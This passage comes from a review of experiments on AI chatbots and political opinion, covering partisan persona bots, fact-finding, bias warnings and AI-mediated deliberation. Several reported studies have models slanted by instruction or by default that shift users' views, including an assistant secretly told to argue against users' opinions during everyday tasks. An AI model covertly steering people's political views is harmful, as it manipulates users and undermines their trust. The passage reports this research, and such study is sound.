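Kang and colleagues suspect that a model given only a label such as "Republican" answers as outsiders imagine a Republican would. They instead gave models lengthy life stories in interview form, which brought the answers up to 87% closer to those of real partisans. They generated the stories with base models because they found that fine-tuned assistants often revert to a cautious, professional and liberal voice. Post-training may therefore make it harder for an assistant to imitate people unlike its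 default persona, though this study wasn't designed to isolate that effect.

An assistant could also show people the survey results. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues for this, citing research in which accurate charts of opinion increased agreement across party lines. Charts are less engaging than conversation but avoid its risk of caricaturing people's views.

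### An opponent who agrees

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans each chose a political issue, wrote down a position on it and estimated how far Democrats and Republicans would agree. They then had a short chat with GPT-4.1, which played a supporter of their own party or the other one. The researchers controlled whether it agreed or disagreed with them.

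People who talked with an agreeing chatbot from the other party felt 4.3 points warmer towards that party than people who talked with an agreeing chatbot from their own party. They also thought the other party's position was 11.3 points closer to their own on a 100-point scale.

When a chatbot from participants' own party disagreed with them, polarisation also fell, but mostly because they felt less warm towards their own side and saw it as further from themselves. A smaller gap between the parties therefore isn't always a sign of more goodwill. Participants' own positions on the issue barely changed in any group.

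When 1,627 participants answered again at least four weeks later, almost every effect had disappeared. The exception was that people whose own-party chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party as further from their own view.

Kim and colleagues measured how far apart participants thought the parties were, but did not check where the parties actually stood. The researchers told the chatbot to agree, whether or not many real partisans would have. If most Republicans oppose a policy and a "Republican" chatbot supports it, a Democrat who then sees less distance between the parties has become less accurate. The experiment shows that one short chat can change beliefs about a whole party, at least temporarily, but the change could make those beliefs more or less accurate.

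People also preferred the chatbot that came from their own party and agreed with them. If users can choose, they may avoid conversations that challenge their expectations. In experiments on personal conflicts, many people similarly preferred a flattering adviser.

### Looking up the facts

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI leaves people better informed on political questions that have factual answers. In the study, 1,147 UK residents rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. They then researched two of the topics, using either a search engine or a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral, and rated the statements again.

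Research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones, and its effect was nearly the same for people who used a chatbot as for people who used search. The estimated effect of research was 0.26, and the difference between the two groups was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner.

Participants moved towards progressive opinions on the topics they researched, and again the shift was about the same whether they used AI or search. This makes the material available on these topics, or the evidence itself, a likelier cause than the models' political lean.

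In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found that Americans using ChatGPT learned more about crime rates and vaccine safety than a group with no outside help, and about as much as people using Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters a chatbot with access to the official guides to the November 2024 referendums. Those voters answered in-depth questions better than people with an ordinary digital guide, and were less overconfident.

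Luettgau's team ran another trial with 1,711 people to test whether a slanted chatbot would do harm. They told GPT-4o either to support the user's existing view or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction made a measurable difference to what people learned. That is encouraging, but choosing the side at random weakens the test of persuasion. If a chatbot pushed half its users towards the truth and half away from it, the average effect could be zero despite many people being misled.

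### Conversations with a slanted model

Other experiments measure which way a model shifts people's views. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a version of GPT-3.5 instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants didn't know the model might be biased. They discussed obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end, and then played a mayor dividing up a city's remaining budget.

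Participants moved their budgets towards the model's politics, even when their own were the opposite. Democrats who talked with the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

Opinions on the obscure topics mostly moved the same way. The exception was topics that liberals tend to favour, where the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one because the neutral model had already moved people in both parties in a liberal direction. The neutral model may have had a slight liberal lean, or people may have liked these policies once they heard what they were, so a change of opinion after talking with an AI doesn't by itself show that the AI distorted anything.

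*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) studied the lean that models already had, whereas Fisher's models were following instructions to be partisan. The researchers recruited 935 registered American voters during the 2024 presidential campaign and had 695 of them discuss Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. They didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, but the models spoke more favourably about Biden than about Trump. After five exchanges, Biden's lead in the sample had grown from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Among voters who started out neutral, 24% moved towards him.

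The models' lean is a plausible cause of that shift, and neutral voters tended to move more when their model's answers favoured Biden more. But Potter and colleagues caution that they can't tell which feature of the conversations changed people's minds. As evidence of where the lean comes from, they also report that in a simulated vote, the base version of Mistral's Mixtral model chose Biden 47 times out of 100, while its fine-tuned version chose him every time.

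A model can pull people in different directions on different issues. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with legislators, judges and voters and found that models often look moderate overall because strong left-wing positions on some subjects offset strong right-wing ones on others. In their experiment, voters who discussed an issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards its position. An audit that reported only a model's average lean would miss these differences between issues.

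Models that try to persuade have a larger effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a conversation with GPT-4o changed UK adults' opinions by 2.94 points on a 100-point scale, or 41%, more than a written message from the same model did. Those figures imply that the conversation changed opinions by about 10 points in total.

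### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

These participants had agreed to discuss politics for a study. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens in ordinary use. The researchers built a chat assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After a four-week introduction, they secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

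Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single open attempt at persuasion at the end of the study moved them by 0.36. Those effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points of support for paying everyone $1,500 a month.

The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. But even among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a full discussion. People in this group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

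This is reassuring for someone asking for a recipe, but less so for someone who brings a political argument to an assistant, because that person has already raised the subject and may discuss it at length. A smaller test in the same study is closer to this situation. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which either presented it favourably or gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

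### Warnings weaken good advice too

Telling people that an AI may be biased can protect them, but it can also make them reject accurate information. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment from December 2025 and January 2026 in which 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was instructed to argue for the consensus among academic economists and to stay truthful.

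Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources. The strongest version of this message also described the possible politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed a picture of him with a leading politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share of people who completely abandoned the misconception dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. Warned participants wrote more and argued more rather than losing interest, and the assistant had to spend its three rounds defending itself even though its claims were accurate.

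The same kind of message appears much more useful when the AI is trying to manipulate people. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned participants that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced the change in people's political views by about half. A general warning worked about as well as one that revealed which side the chatbot would take, and overall trust in AI didn't fall significantly.

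Fisher and colleagues found that participants who noticed their model's bias were influenced as much as those who didn't. This is compatible with the later result, because participants weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias. Some may have noticed it because it was stronger in their conversations, for example, or only after it had changed their minds.

Together, the two experiments suggest that a warning about bias makes people more resistant to both truthful and slanted assistants, though neither team tested whether it helps people tell the two apart. Accusing assistants of bias could therefore do harm even when the accusation is partly true, as audits suggest it often is, because people who distrust an assistant's politics would also be less likely to let it correct their factual mistakes.

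### Statements that both sides can accept

AI can also work with what people on each side have actually written. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a system of this kind, the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
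2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A reward model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. Members vote and criticise the winner. The system then writes new drafts that take account of the criticism, and the group votes again.

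The system uses rankings because adding up scores would reward people who exaggerate how strongly they feel. The researchers tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to the approval the system's statements received.

The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements gave majority and minority opinions roughly proportional weight, while the revised ones gave minority opinions more than proportional weight.

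This standard resembles the neutrality test that Stray's team proposed, since under both a good statement is one that people on different sides approve of. Their approval doesn't make the statement true. If everyone in a group wrongly believes that crime is rising, the winning statement may repeat the mistake. A vague statement could also win because it avoids the real disagreement. And people can become less divided without understanding each other better.

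Some critics object to steering discussion towards consensus at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who argues that Habermas never intended this. The report on democratic deliberation that recommends opinion charts similarly distinguishes AI that finds agreement already present in people's opinions from AI that writes the agreement for them. The Habermas Machine does some of both, since it writes the wording itself but bases it on people's opinions.

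Newer projects change who takes part. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because most people don't have time to read and write through several rounds. This could involve far more people, but an inaccurate representative would bring back the problem of caricature. *Agora* (2026) lets people practise finding consensus with AI characters based on the voices of real people. Persuading people to join may still be difficult. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to take part in a discussion when AI would run it.

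### Comparing the designs

| Study | Who speaks for the other side | What counts as correct | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | A chatbot playing a typical partisan | The other party's survey answers | One week (warmth only) |
| Kim and colleagues | A chatbot with an assigned opinion | No standard | At least four weeks |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Nobody in particular | Statements the researchers classed as true or false | Right after research |
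| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Nobody in particular | The consensus among economists | Right after the chat |
| Velez and colleagues | An assistant arguing against the user | No standard | Three weeks (social media test) |
| Tessler and colleagues | The participants themselves | No standard beyond the group's approval | During the discussion |

Only the environmental experiment compared people's beliefs about the other party with that party's actual opinions, and it had no control group for that comparison. The best-controlled studies were about warmth, facts or persuasion instead. An assistant could do well on all three and still leave its users wrong about what the other party thinks.

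Its standard is also unavailable in a private quarrel. Researchers can use a survey of Republicans to correct a chatbot's portrayal of a Republican, but an assistant that speaks for Daniel can only guess at his views unless he tells it what he thinks, as the partners who used ASIDE could.

How long the effects last seems to depend on what changed. The added warmth towards the other party mostly disappeared within a week, and the belief that it was closer than expected was gone after a month. The effects of arguments about a particular subject may last longer. More than half of the effect in the social media test remained after three weeks, and Potter and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories for over two months.

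Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that repeated conversations could build lasting warmth, since a chatbot is always available. The eight-week experiment is the only one here that repeated its message over a long period, and its weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. But its participants averaged only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income, so it is weak evidence of what regular, substantial conversations with the other side would do.
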